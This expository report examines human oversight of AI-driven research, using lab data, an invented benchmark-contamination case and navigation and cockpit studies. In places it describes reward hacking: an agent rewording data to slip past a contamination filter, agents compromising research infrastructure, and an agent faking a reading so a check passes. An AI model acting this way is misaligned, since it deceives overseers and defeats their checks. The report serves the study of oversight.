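# Overseeing AI-driven research that no individual human fully understands

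## How AI-driven research is divided among people and agents

AI-driven research is research in which AI systems do a large share of the work that trained researchers used to do. The best-documented examples come from the companies that build AI models, which use their current models to help develop the next ones. The models work as *AI agents*, meaning that they carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor, a shell (a window for typing commands to a computer) or a database. A researcher gives an agent a goal, and the agent reads files, writes a program, runs it, checks the result and tries again, sometimes for hours and sometimes with the help of other agents that it starts.

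The work forms a *research pipeline* that runs from choosing a question through design, building, running, analysis and reporting to acting on the result. At *handoffs*, one person, team or agent passes work to another that did not see how it was made. The receiver gets a file and usually a short description, but not what the maker knew and did not write down.

Large projects have always divided understanding among people to some degree. In a drug trial, the chemist, the ward nurse and the statistician each know things that the other two could not check. *Partitioned understanding* is the state in which some person or agent understands each part of a project, but no one understands the whole. When an agent designs an experiment, writes the code and summarizes the outcome, there may be parts of the project that no person has ever looked at, and the manager who signs off on the result may know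 it only through the agent's summary.

When no member of a group understands the whole of its research, the group's ability to produce results it has good reason to trust, and to catch bad ones, depends first on who does what.

### Six phases of the work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, provides a useful breakdown of AI research and development in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is the database that economists use to break about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Its entry for computer researchers is too coarse to help here, since the first task listed would cover almost anything a person does with a computer. So Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho drew up more than sixty tasks of their own, from earlier literature and brainstorming, and grouped them into six phases.

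| Phase | The work | What typically passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing what to work on, what to continue, where to put people and computing power | A question and a budget |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | A plan for an experiment |
| Build | Code and datasets | A program, a dataset, a test |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | A trained model, logs, scores |
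| Analyze | Making sense of experiments and of how models behave | A finding |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | A memo or recommendation, which goes back to whoever decides |

Epoch AI uses the run phase as an example. The phase starts with a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with a score) and its supporting software, and ends with a set of final results. Within it, Epoch AI separates watching runs in progress, keeping the computer clusters healthy and keeping the live service stable, so one phase can contain several handoffs. The list follows the way people do research today, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it would not fit agents that made progress in a quite different way.

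The three researchers also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (no use) to 5 (the AI works end to end with little or no human involvement). They call the ratings quite subjective, but the scale itself is useful. At level 2, a person directs and reviews everything. At level 3, the AI does large chunks of the task, while the person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At level 4, the AI "leads": it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Between levels 3 and 4, the person's role changes from assembling the work to approving it, and someone who approves work can know much less about it than someone who assembled it.

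People still make most of the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which describes how the company's own researchers use agents, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI also sorted its coding agents' output by Epoch AI's phases and found that only a minimal fraction was high-level planning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division, in which the company's model, Claude, carries out well-specified experiments as well as skilled people or better but lags far behind them in choosing goals.

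Anthropic tested Claude models on smaller decisions, using research sessions from January to March 2026. It picked out 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour, showed the models only the work up to that moment, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The comparison is lopsided because Anthropic deliberately chose moments where the human had room to improve and a Claude did the judging, so the rise between the two models is more informative than either score.

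In the design phase, agents can already do the whole job on a suitable problem. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured progress from the weak supervisor's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A person who wrote the rubric and read the final score would know how the project began and ended, but would know only as much about the work in between as they chose to read.

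Agents now do most of the building, at least where that means writing code, and a growing share of the running. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude isolated the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix, which Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. At OpenAI, technical help and monitoring runs were among the uses of agents that grew most noticeably between January and August 2026.

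That growth has also meant that researchers ask each other for help less often. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers brought their broken experiments, but attendance has fallen and one team has stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee says that asking a colleague to help get a script running used to create "a little mutual awareness", and that asking Claude creates none. These small favours were probably one way people learned what neighbouring teams were doing. If so, agents are removing some of the informal contact that made it tolerable for each person to understand only part of the research, and productivity figures would not measure the loss.

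People and agents share the work of analysis. Agents trace faults and sift results, while Anthropic says people are still better at judging which results to trust. At OpenAI, agents' output grew over the year in every phase, including communication. Epoch AI raises the possibility that the memo summarizing key takeaways, which is the part many managers read, will disappear from the pipeline if agents have other ways of telling each other what they found.

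### How much of the work agents do

OpenAI's most quoted figure is that, as of mid-August 2026, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been below that of the people. OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by adding up the time that agents spend running, including agents launched by other agents, and dividing by eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) works this out to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, which does not mean that one agent did three days of a researcher's work, since many agents run at once. Four agents that each ran for six hours without making progress would still add three agent-workdays to the total. OpenAI also uses "researcher" for anyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

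Agent use is uneven across researchers. At the prices outside customers pay, the median researcher's agent usage came to more than $600 a day, and usage at the 90th percentile came to more than $7,000. A researcher at the 90th percentile is responsible for roughly ten times as much agent activity as a typical colleague, but has the same number of hours to review it.

Agents still need steering. OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a person and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out cases where the classifier could not tell. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. People were evidently paying enough attention to step in, but a large minority of these tasks, each equivalent to half a day or more of skilled work, were completed without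 any intervention.

Anthropic's figures look more dramatic, partly because of what it measures. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judges success here too, and it counts a session as a success only if the agent clearly succeeded without corrections. OpenAI counts a task as a success even when a person had to step in, so the two companies' success rates shouldn't be compared.

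Anthropic itself calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Lines of code measure quantity, and coding is only part of research. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Kwa (2026) applied standard economic models to the eightfold figure. Assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion with which others at METR disagree, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumption about quality.

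Staff estimates are higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, with good reason. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that also relied on a staff survey. It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own past research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

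In September Anthropic moved to a measure that more directly addresses who is in charge. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and where computing power goes. On the first, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, as Campbell (2026) reported for the technology site Engadget in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" is also Epoch AI's word for level 4. If Anthropic means it in that sense, a person still supervises and approves that quarter of the work, and Claude may do much of the rest under closer direction. The share is unlikely to stay at 26%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's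 internal research by mid-2027. This projection extends a trend in one company's own data, so it warrants the usual caution about extrapolation.

All of these are companies' measurements of themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, gave an outside estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and the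 team was not unanimous, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

The public part of the case rests on an index that merges many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had climbed 1.9 times as steeply since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good those models were, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

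METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had mattered a good deal in late 2025. It also reported that AI could not yet contribute highly significantly to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

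Staff who voted in informal office-chat polls in October estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but the gap between twelve and two is informative even if twelve is far too high. A quick experiment may have to wait for a slow training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping. One researcher METR interviewed said colleagues used to skip some experiments because setting up a single idea could take a day or two, and that with AI help they now try far more. Each additional experiment produces another result to interpret, and some results may never be interpreted.

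Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore get METR's conclusion without most of the work behind it. Public evidence on the subject was no better at the start of the year. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described it as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

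### An invented example: the two-point gain

None of these figures describes what a handoff can hide. The following case is fictional, though every step in it is ordinary.

A company wants its next model to be better at science. It measures this with a 1,000-question benchmark, on which its current model scores 71%. The data team asks an agent to create a new data mixture, which sets how much of each kind of text goes into training. The agent adds, among much else, several thousand worked exercises from a website for students and rewords them in a uniform style. The team checks a sample of the new data for quality, duplicates, copyright problems and personal information, and approves it.

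The training team trains one model on the old mixture and another on the new, keeping everything else equal. Both runs finish without faults. The evaluation team runs the benchmark several times on both models to rule out luck, and the new model scores 73. The safety team looks for new dangerous behaviour and finds none. An agent then reports in a one-page summary that the new mixture raises the science score by two points without reducing safety. A manager reads the summary and approves the mixture for the company's largest training run.

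But 70 of the benchmark's questions came from that same website, and the new model was trained on those questions and their answers. A model that scores 71% would get about 50 of them right without having seen them. Memorizing the other 20 would add two points on a test of 1,000 questions, which is the entire gain.

The data team knows that the website is in the training mixture, but not that the test questions came from it, because the company keeps the questions away from anyone who prepares training data so that they can't tailor the data to the test. The evaluation team knows where the questions came from but has never seen a list of the mixture's sources. An automatic filter compares the questions with the training data, but it searches for identical wording, and the agent had changed the wording when it tidied the text.

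Each team performed a *local check*, a test of one part of the work against that part's own requirements. The teams were right that the data was clean by the data team's criteria, the training runs were sound, and the score was repeatable. An *end-to-end check* tests the final result against the purpose of the whole project, which here was to make a model that is better at science. Somebody could have written a few hundred fresh questions, tested both models on them, and seen the two-point difference disappear, but no team was responsible for doing this.

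### Oversight and the oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says that people have *oversight* of a research process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-written output for errors. By this definition, the manager's power to say no was not enough to give the company in the example oversight of its research, because the manager lacked the necessary understanding. An engineer on the data team who remembered the website had some of that understanding but no say in the decision.

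Chan and colleagues then separate three quantities that are easy to run together. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the process needs. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to provide it, which includes expertise as well as labour and monitoring tools. *Oversight achieved* is what people actually do. The *oversight gap* is the difference between the first and the last:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

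Suppose a team's agents propose 100 code changes a day, and each needs a careful reading. The reviewers have the time and skill to read 60, but with a deadline close, they read 30. Demand for oversight is 100, capacity is 60, achieved oversight is 30, and the gap between demand and achieved oversight is 70. Hiring more reviewers raises capacity but may not narrow the gap, because the deadline limited the reviewers to 30. Real oversight is harder to count than code changes, and people disagree about how much of it is justified. Chan and colleagues therefore ask what makes demand rise or fall, not how high it should be.

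Automation can raise or lower all three quantities. Agents leave extensive logs, so their work can be easier to audit than a person's. An employer can also monitor an agent continuously, which few people would tolerate for themselves. Agents can help with the checking; at Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed code changes. If agents do the routine work, researchers have more time for oversight. But Chan and colleagues note that if researchers spend that time on more research, the demand for oversight would rise again.

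A company with capable agents may employ fewer researchers, leaving fewer people to check the work. Those who remain may lose the hands-on knowledge of the code that lets them sense when something is wrong. One Anthropic employee said of days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Faster progress also makes each decision matter more, because the step from one model to the next gets bigger.

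The errors that oversight has to catch also differ in kind. The contaminated data in the example got there by accident. The agent was looking for good exercises, found some and tidied them, and did not intend the overlap with the test. *Misaligned behaviour* is behaviour by an AI system that serves an aim its developers or users did not intend. A common form is *reward hacking*, scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward. The example would be a case of reward hacking if the agent had been told to find data that raises the science score, had worked out which websites the questions probably came from, and had reworded the exercises because it had learned that identical wording does not survive the filter. The dataset could be the same, line for line, as could the two points and the one-page summary, and only the record of how the agent did the work would differ.

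The distinction matters for checking because accidents are no more likely to occur in unchecked work than in checked work. If a team inspects a random tenth of its agents' work, it should find about a tenth of the accidents, provided that it recognizes them. That estimate doesn't hold for an agent that chooses its actions by what will get past the inspectors. In one such case, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training on July 20, 2026, after it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

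Oversight can also fall short because there is too much work to read or because the work is too hard to understand. Chan and colleagues treat volume as raising the demand for oversight and difficulty as lowering the capacity for it. Agents produce experiments, code and decisions faster than people do, so reviewers may fall behind even when each item is easy to understand. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. More reviewers, or a good way of choosing what to review, can help with volume. But if an agent's result depends on new mathematics that no one on the staff can follow, more time to read it would not help. The staff would need a proof that a machine can check or an explanation that a person can understand.

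The two-point gain fits neither description very well. The new data was far too large for anyone to read in full, but finding the error didn't require that. A list of sources would have fitted on a page, and anyone on either team would have understood at once what it meant for a test set and a training set to share a website. The evaluation team could have doubled its staff and expertise and still missed the error if only the data team had that list.

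## How a ship's navigation team catches its own errors

The teams in the two-point example did their own jobs well and still let an error through. Navigation teams on large naval ships also divide the work so that nobody follows all of it. Their members make mistakes constantly, but the positions they mark on the chart are good enough to bring a warship into harbour.

In 1984 Edwin Hutchins, a research psychologist at a US Navy laboratory, began going to sea to study how people think at work. He had individuals in mind at first, and saw how much of the thinking was spread across the team only after a first period of study at sea, as he recounts in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). This fieldwork led to *distributed cognition*, the study of thinking done by a group of people together with their instruments and records, taken as one system. Its starting point, Hutchins writes in *Enaction, imagination,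 and insight* (2007), is the commonplace that a whole can have properties its parts lack. An ant colony does things that no single ant can do, and a navigation team can be more reliable than any of its members.

### One position fix

Out at sea, one person can navigate a ship. Near land, the crew needs to know the ship's position too often for one person to keep up, so a team of up to ten takes over. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, summarize how this worked on a helicopter carrier based in San Diego, which Hutchins calls the *Palau*. Its team usually worked out the ship's position every three minutes.

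Before each round, the team picks three landmarks. On a signal, two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, measure the landmarks' *bearings*, which are their directions from the ship in degrees clockwise from north. Each bearing taker looks through a telescopic instrument that also shows a scale driven by the gyrocompass, and reads the bearings over an intercom to the recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter sets each bearing on a long-armed protractor, lays the protractor on the chart and draws a line through the landmark. If the bearing is right, the ship is somewhere on that line. Meanwhile, another crew member measures the depth of the water, and the navigator and an assistant supervise.

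A bearing taker can work without knowing where the ship is, and a plotter can work without seeing any landmarks. The team can even use a rule that no one aboard understands. To find the ship's speed in knots, navigators measure how many yards it covers in three minutes and drop two zeros, so 1,500 yards means 15 knots. The rule works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and 100 yards is very nearly a twentieth of a nautical mile. Hutchins notes that virtually all ship navigators know the rule but few know why it works.

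Two lines on a chart cross at a point even if the bearings are wrong, so two bearings give a position but can't reveal an error. A third bearing can reveal one. Three perfect bearings would cross at a single point, and real ones normally form a small triangle, so a large triangle is a sign that something is wrong.

Suppose two bearings are exact and the third is 1° off, on a landmark 3 nautical miles (5,556 metres) away. The faulty line misses the ship by 5,556 × sin 1°, or about 97 metres. If the lines cross at roughly 60°, they form a triangle with sides of about 112 metres. On a 1:20,000 chart, that is more than 5 millimetres, which a plotter would see at once. Hutchins remarks in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* that a navigator's anxiety generally grows in proportion to the triangle's size.

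The triangle doesn't show which bearing is wrong, though, because moving any one of the three lines by 97 metres would close it. To find the error, the crew has to take a bearing again or know something about how bearings go wrong.

### How the team finds its mistakes

For *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins (1989) watched navigation teams on several ships and recorded some of them on audio and video. They found that the teams made errors surprisingly often but detected and corrected virtually all of them themselves, so someone who saw only the finished positions would not have suspected how many there had been.

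"Virtually all" may be an overestimate, because the tally could not include errors that neither the crew nor the researchers noticed. Hutchins had years of practical navigation experience, so he was less likely to miss errors than an observer who couldn't read a chart. The study was also observational, and nobody organized similar crews differently and compared how many errors each missed. The four conditions for detecting an error that Seifert and Hutchins drew from it are therefore informed judgments about what made these teams work.

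The first is *access*. Someone other than the person who made the error must be able to see or hear it, or some trace of it. Sailors call out bearings, repeat them aloud, and work close together. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier chapter by Hutchins, calls the part of the team's work that a member can perceive the "horizon of observation". The second is *knowledge*, either of how the work is done or of what the result should look like. A person also has to be paying *attention*. A high workload causes more errors and leaves people less time to notice them.

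The last condition is *perspective*. To a bearing taker, a bearing may be just three digits on a scale. The plotter has to turn those digits back into a direction, and can notice when the direction is absurd. Bearing takers know what the numbers are for, but their job doesn't require them to think about it, so they miss errors they could have recognized. As a simple remedy, Seifert and Hutchins suggest in the report version of *Learning from Error* that bearing takers be shown the full 360° circle instead of only the small part of the scale visible in the sight.

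On these ships, access and knowledge tended to go together because of how sailors were promoted. A novice started by collecting readings, then moved on to recording them and later to plotting them, so a sailor's career followed the same path as the data. University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a short account of the same fieldwork, adds that senior staff could supervise the lower jobs, and take them over when necessary, because they had done them. A plotter who received a wrong number had once produced such numbers and probably remembered the usual mistakes. Seifert and Hutchins point out that nobody seems to have planned this arrangement.

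That experience helps people explain errors as well as spot them. In one case, a ship was directly west of its harbour at noon, and a novice was asked how much farther west it could go and still be back by 16:00. The novice measured four hours' sailing from the harbour entrance and marked a point far out to sea. A more experienced sailor saw immediately that a ship sailing to that point would get back much too late. The novice had answered the familiar question of how far a ship can travel in four hours instead of the one asked. If the ship was already an hour from harbour, it had three hours to spare and could sail west for half of them, turning back at 13:30. A colleague who can see which question the novice answered can correct the method. Under pressure, according to Seifert and Hutchins, colleagues sometimes just complain or tell the novice to do better, which teaches very little.

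Some ships also have an *evaluator*, a qualified navigator who takes no part in the calculations and watches how the others do them. The evaluator also checks whether the plotted position fits the world outside, which this report calls an end-to-end check. But the evaluator could instead be taking bearings or plotting, and would probably make fewer mistakes than the novice who is doing it. Seifert and Hutchins describe this as a choice between making fewer errors and catching more of them.

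### The *Palau* without its gyrocompass

The three-line check has a weakness, and the *Palau*'s crew met it on the way into harbour. An engineering failure cost the ship its steam, its normal steering and then its main gyrocompass. Without the gyrocompass, the bearing takers could measure only the angle between a landmark and the ship's own bow. To get a bearing from true north, the team had to add four numbers:

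true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

The compass heading now came from a magnetic compass. Variation is the difference between magnetic north and true north, and deviation is the compass error caused by the ship's own metal. A compass heading of 20°, a deviation of 3°, a variation of 14° and a landmark 70° to the right of the bow add up to a true bearing of 107°.

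The crew left out deviation and tried one version of the calculation after another for 38 lines of position, or about thirteen fixes, before they found the mistake. All three bearings in a fix were wrong by the same amount, so comparing them could not expose a bad reading, but the triangles they formed were too large. Hutchins reconstructed the discovery from video. The plotter nudged the protractor arm slightly clockwise on the first landmark, then on the second, and apparently pictured the same movement on the third. Each nudge made the triangle smaller. Because moving clockwise on the scale gives a larger number, all three bearings needed a small addition, as they would if deviation had been left out. Hutchins concedes that the video does not show the last step, from the common shift to the missing term.

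The crew was lucky in one respect, because an error common to all three bearings does not always produce a triangle. Suppose a compass adds 1° to every bearing and the landmarks are 3 nautical miles away, evenly spaced around the ship. Each line then misses the ship by 97 metres, on the same side as seen from its landmark. The three lines form a triangle around the ship with sides of about 336 metres, three times as long as those from a single bad bearing.

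Now suppose the ship and all three landmarks lie on one circle, 3 nautical miles across. With the same compass error, the three lines cross at a single point, so the fix looks perfect, but that point is 97 metres from the ship.

The reason is the theorem from school geometry that the places from which two landmarks appear a given angle apart lie on a circle through both landmarks. Adding 1° to two bearings leaves the angle between them unchanged, so the plotted lines from the first and second landmarks must cross on the circle through those landmarks and the ship. Likewise, the lines from the second and third landmarks must cross on the circle through those two and the ship. When the two circles are the same, the line from the second landmark can meet that circle at only one point besides the landmark itself, so both crossings must be there. The distance from that point to the ship is the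 circle's diameter multiplied by the sine of the compass error, which gives the 97 metres.

So the third bearing catches a bearing taker's careless mistakes but doesn't reliably catch compass errors. To catch those, a team can choose landmarks that don't lie near a common circle with the ship, or use a measurement that doesn't depend on the compass, such as depth. In *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a thread on a mariners' forum, a contributor who saw this work on Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987 confirms Hutchins's description, but adds that a second team elsewhere in the ship was plotting the ship's position by radar at the same time. Radar measures distance as well as direction, and a compass error doesn't affect the distances.

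The breakdown also forced the crew to reorganize, because the old routine could not handle four-part sums for three landmarks every few minutes. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a rather chaotic search, after which the team settled into a stable arrangement that a good designer might have chosen. The crew worked out some of this arrangement deliberately, but not the division of the mental work. Each person adjusted to what the task seemed to require at that moment, and the adjustments fitted together. Hutchins argues that the organization found the solution before any of its members did.

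Suppose a recorder, while waiting for the next bearing, adds the compass heading and the variation, which are the same for all three landmarks, and passes on the sum. The plotter then stops doing that part of the addition. Within a few rounds they have a division of labour that neither of them proposed. Groups of AI agents, or of people and agents, could presumably settle into working arrangements in the same way, and a manager could not find out who was checking what by asking for the plan. The *Palau* also shows that a team can coordinate well enough to keep producing numbers even when every number is wrong.

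### The four conditions in an AI research pipeline

AI research should do best on access. An agent's log can hold every command it ran and every file it opened, whereas a sailor's mental arithmetic leaves no record. In the two-point example, someone could probably have found the name of the students' website in the agent's log at any time.

A later accident at sea shows why that may not help. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston, and within about an hour the cable to its satellite-positioning antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from the last known one plus speed and compass heading. It sounded an alarm that lasted less than a second and showed two short codes, about a sixth of the size of the position figures beside them. The codes stayed on the display for some 34 hours while officers plotted the positions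 it showed. The autopilot checked those positions against its own dead-reckoned ones, but both were now estimated from the same compass and speed readings. They agreed, so no alarm sounded, and the ship ran aground (Lützhöft and Dekker, *On Your Watch*, 2002).

Lützhöft and Dekker distinguish data that hindsight shows to have been available from data that people could observe at the time. The officers had the first kind, as does a supervisor with ten thousand pages of agent logs. Making those data observable takes tools that flag unusual lines, or someone with a reason to look for them.

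Organizations also restrict access on purpose, as the company in the example did with its test questions. Someone there needed permission to see both where the questions came from and what went into the training data.

Knowledge is the condition that automation is most likely to erode. Today's senior researchers wrote their own data-cleaning scripts and watched their own training runs fail, so they have a sense of how a bad dataset affects later stages of the work. If agents take over those jobs, the next generation of supervisors will be like plotters who have never taken a bearing. The loss would take years to notice, because experienced people will stay in their posts and companies will see excellent productivity in the meantime. AI reviewers could partly make up for it, since agents can do the lower jobs themselves and may have more experience of how such work goes wrong than a human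 supervisor ever had. Human experience is also an imperfect guide to agents' mistakes, which may differ from the ones people make. To learn an agent's typical errors, a researcher would have to do or closely follow the work that the agent was supposed to take over.

Attention is scarce both on ships and in research groups, especially for the researchers who run the most agents. Research groups could copy how ships deal with this. The plotter doesn't have to remember to check the bearings, because the job is to draw them as lines on the chart, and a bad bearing shows up in the drawing. By contrast, the manager in the two-point example could read the summary and approve the data without doing anything that would have revealed the error.

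The evaluation team knew where its questions came from. If it had always reported scores by source, the report would have shown that the new model gained 20 correct answers on the 70 questions from the students' website and none on the other 930. That would have looked suspicious even without the data team's list. The breakdown would not have proved that the answers had leaked, just as a large triangle does not prove which bearing is wrong, but the team would have known to check those 70 questions.

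The same table would also have supplied a second perspective. A benchmark score of 73 passes along a pipeline much as three digits pass along an intercom, and each recipient can handle it correctly without asking what it means. The equivalent of showing bearing takers the whole circle would be to tell the agent that prepares the data that the score is meant to measure how well the model handles science problems it has not seen. An agent that knew this might have flagged a website full of exam-style exercises. But the information would also help an agent that wanted to raise the score illegitimately, so the remedy has a larger downside than it did on the ship.

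To fill the evaluator's role, a research group could appoint a competent researcher to follow selected results from raw data to final memo, with no results of their own to deliver. The position would be hard to protect because every deadline would give the group a reason to reassign that person to producing results.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Some criticism of Hutchins concerns vocabulary. Button (1997), in *Book Review*, admired the description of navigation but objected to calling a team a computational machine, and argued that the account of what the navigators do would be no weaker without any talk of cognition. If that is right, it matters little here, because a plotter can see a bad bearing and knows how bearings go bad, whether or not anyone calls this a computation. Hutchins acknowledges another complaint, that the book says almost nothing about how navigators use their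 bodies. The later study of the plotter's hand on the protractor partly responded to this complaint. His earlier analysis of the same incident had failed to explain how the crew found the missing term.

A more serious difficulty is that navigation is routine. Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science who reviewed the book, wrote that Hutchins should have addressed the objection that applying routine knowledge is hugely different from producing new knowledge. Latour thought the objection had an answer, because historians had found that discoveries, too, belong more to whole laboratories and their instruments than to solitary minds. That may well be true of discovery, but it doesn't remove the problem for error detection. The *Palau*'s crew repeated one task every three minutes, with tools refined over centuries, and always had a fair idea of where the ship should be. Researchers with a surprising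 result often have no such expectation, so they lack one of the two kinds of knowledge that would let them call it wrong.

Navigators can also check their work against the physical world within minutes. If a fix is badly off, the depth won't match the chart or a buoy will turn up on the wrong side. A research group that chooses the wrong data for a large training run may not find out for months, and may still miss the mistake then if it judges the outcome with the same contaminated benchmark. Latour points out that people had to prepare the world near a harbour before navigators could use it this way. Surveyors and engineers placed landmarks and charted them so that ships could check their positions. AI research has few such landmarks. Somebody has to write the kind of fresh test questions that would have exposed the two-point gain, and keep them apart from the work they are meant to check.

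Finally, the sailors shared a goal. Seifert and Hutchins observed that each member seemed to take responsibility for every part of the process to which he could contribute, and nobody gained from a small triangle in the wrong place. An agent trained to produce small triangles might gain from one. If it had the first two bearings, it could calculate where those lines cross, work out the bearing from there to the third landmark, and report that number without looking through the sight. All three lines would meet at a point, so the fix would look accurate to the plotter, but the third bearing would no longer provide any check.

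## How cockpits divide knowledge between pilots and automation

The instruments on the *Palau* only gave readings. An airline cockpit also has computers that fly the plane, and its two pilots have to know enough about what those computers are doing to notice a fault and take over. Aviation researchers have studied this problem since at least the early 1980s. Some of their findings concern instruments that help pilots a great deal, and this section starts with one of those.

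### The speed card and the markers

An airliner's wing is shaped for fast flight. Below a certain speed it *stalls*, meaning that it no longer produces enough lift. To land, the crew extends panels called slats and flaps, which let the plane fly more slowly, but extending them at too high a speed strains them. The crew therefore has to extend them in stages, each near a particular speed that depends on the plane's weight.

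Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes this task on the MD-80, a mid-sized jet, based on airline manuals and more than 100 flights he observed. One pilot flies while the other, called the *pilot not flying*, handles the radio, the aircraft's systems and the checklists.

About half an hour before landing, when there is little else to do, the pilot not flying reads the plane's weight from a display and opens a booklet to the card for that weight. The card for 122,000 pounds gives 227 knots as the lowest safe speed for maneuvering with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out, 152 with the flaps at 15°, and 128 for landing with the flaps at 40°. The pilot not flying props the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. The pilot flying repeats them, and each pilot moves four markers on the edge of their own speed dial to those values.

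As the plane slows, the needle approaches the first marker. The pilot flying calls for the next wing setting, and the pilot not flying checks the speed and moves the lever. Before landing, both compare their markers with the card and with the other pilot's dial. At 500 feet the pilot not flying might call "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down", which means four knots above the target speed and descending at 700 feet a minute. Once the flaps are in their final position, the pilot not flying also calls out if the speed is more than five knots off target. A separate orange marker shows the target speed. Its base happens to be about ten knots wide, so a pilot can check the five-knot limit by seeing whether the needle points at any part of it.

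Neither pilot has to remember 227 or read it off the dial again. They only need to remember which wing setting goes with which marker. Hutchins argues that the markers let pilots see whether a needle is near a mark instead of recalling and comparing numbers. In his view, the memory belongs to the cockpit, and the markers do not improve the pilots' own. The card also records the weight the crew assumed earlier, so a pilot who doubts the speeds can compare that weight with the weight display a few inches above the card.

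This way of dividing knowledge is much safer than the one in the two-point example. The pilots don't have to keep everything in mind, but standard training gives them both the same background, so either could work the speeds out again from the manual.

This arrangement can miss an error on the card itself, because comparing both dials with the card shows only that the pilots copied it correctly. Defense Daily's *Transcription Mistake Led to Tailstrike Accident* describes a take-off from Auckland in March 2003 in which a "2" instead of a "3" on the card got past several defences, and the tail hit the runway. Hutchins calls his own account somewhat stylized, and *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* argues that it falls short of describing how crew and cockpit work together. His account covers a routine task going well, with markers that stay where the pilots put them.

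### Automation that changes what it is doing

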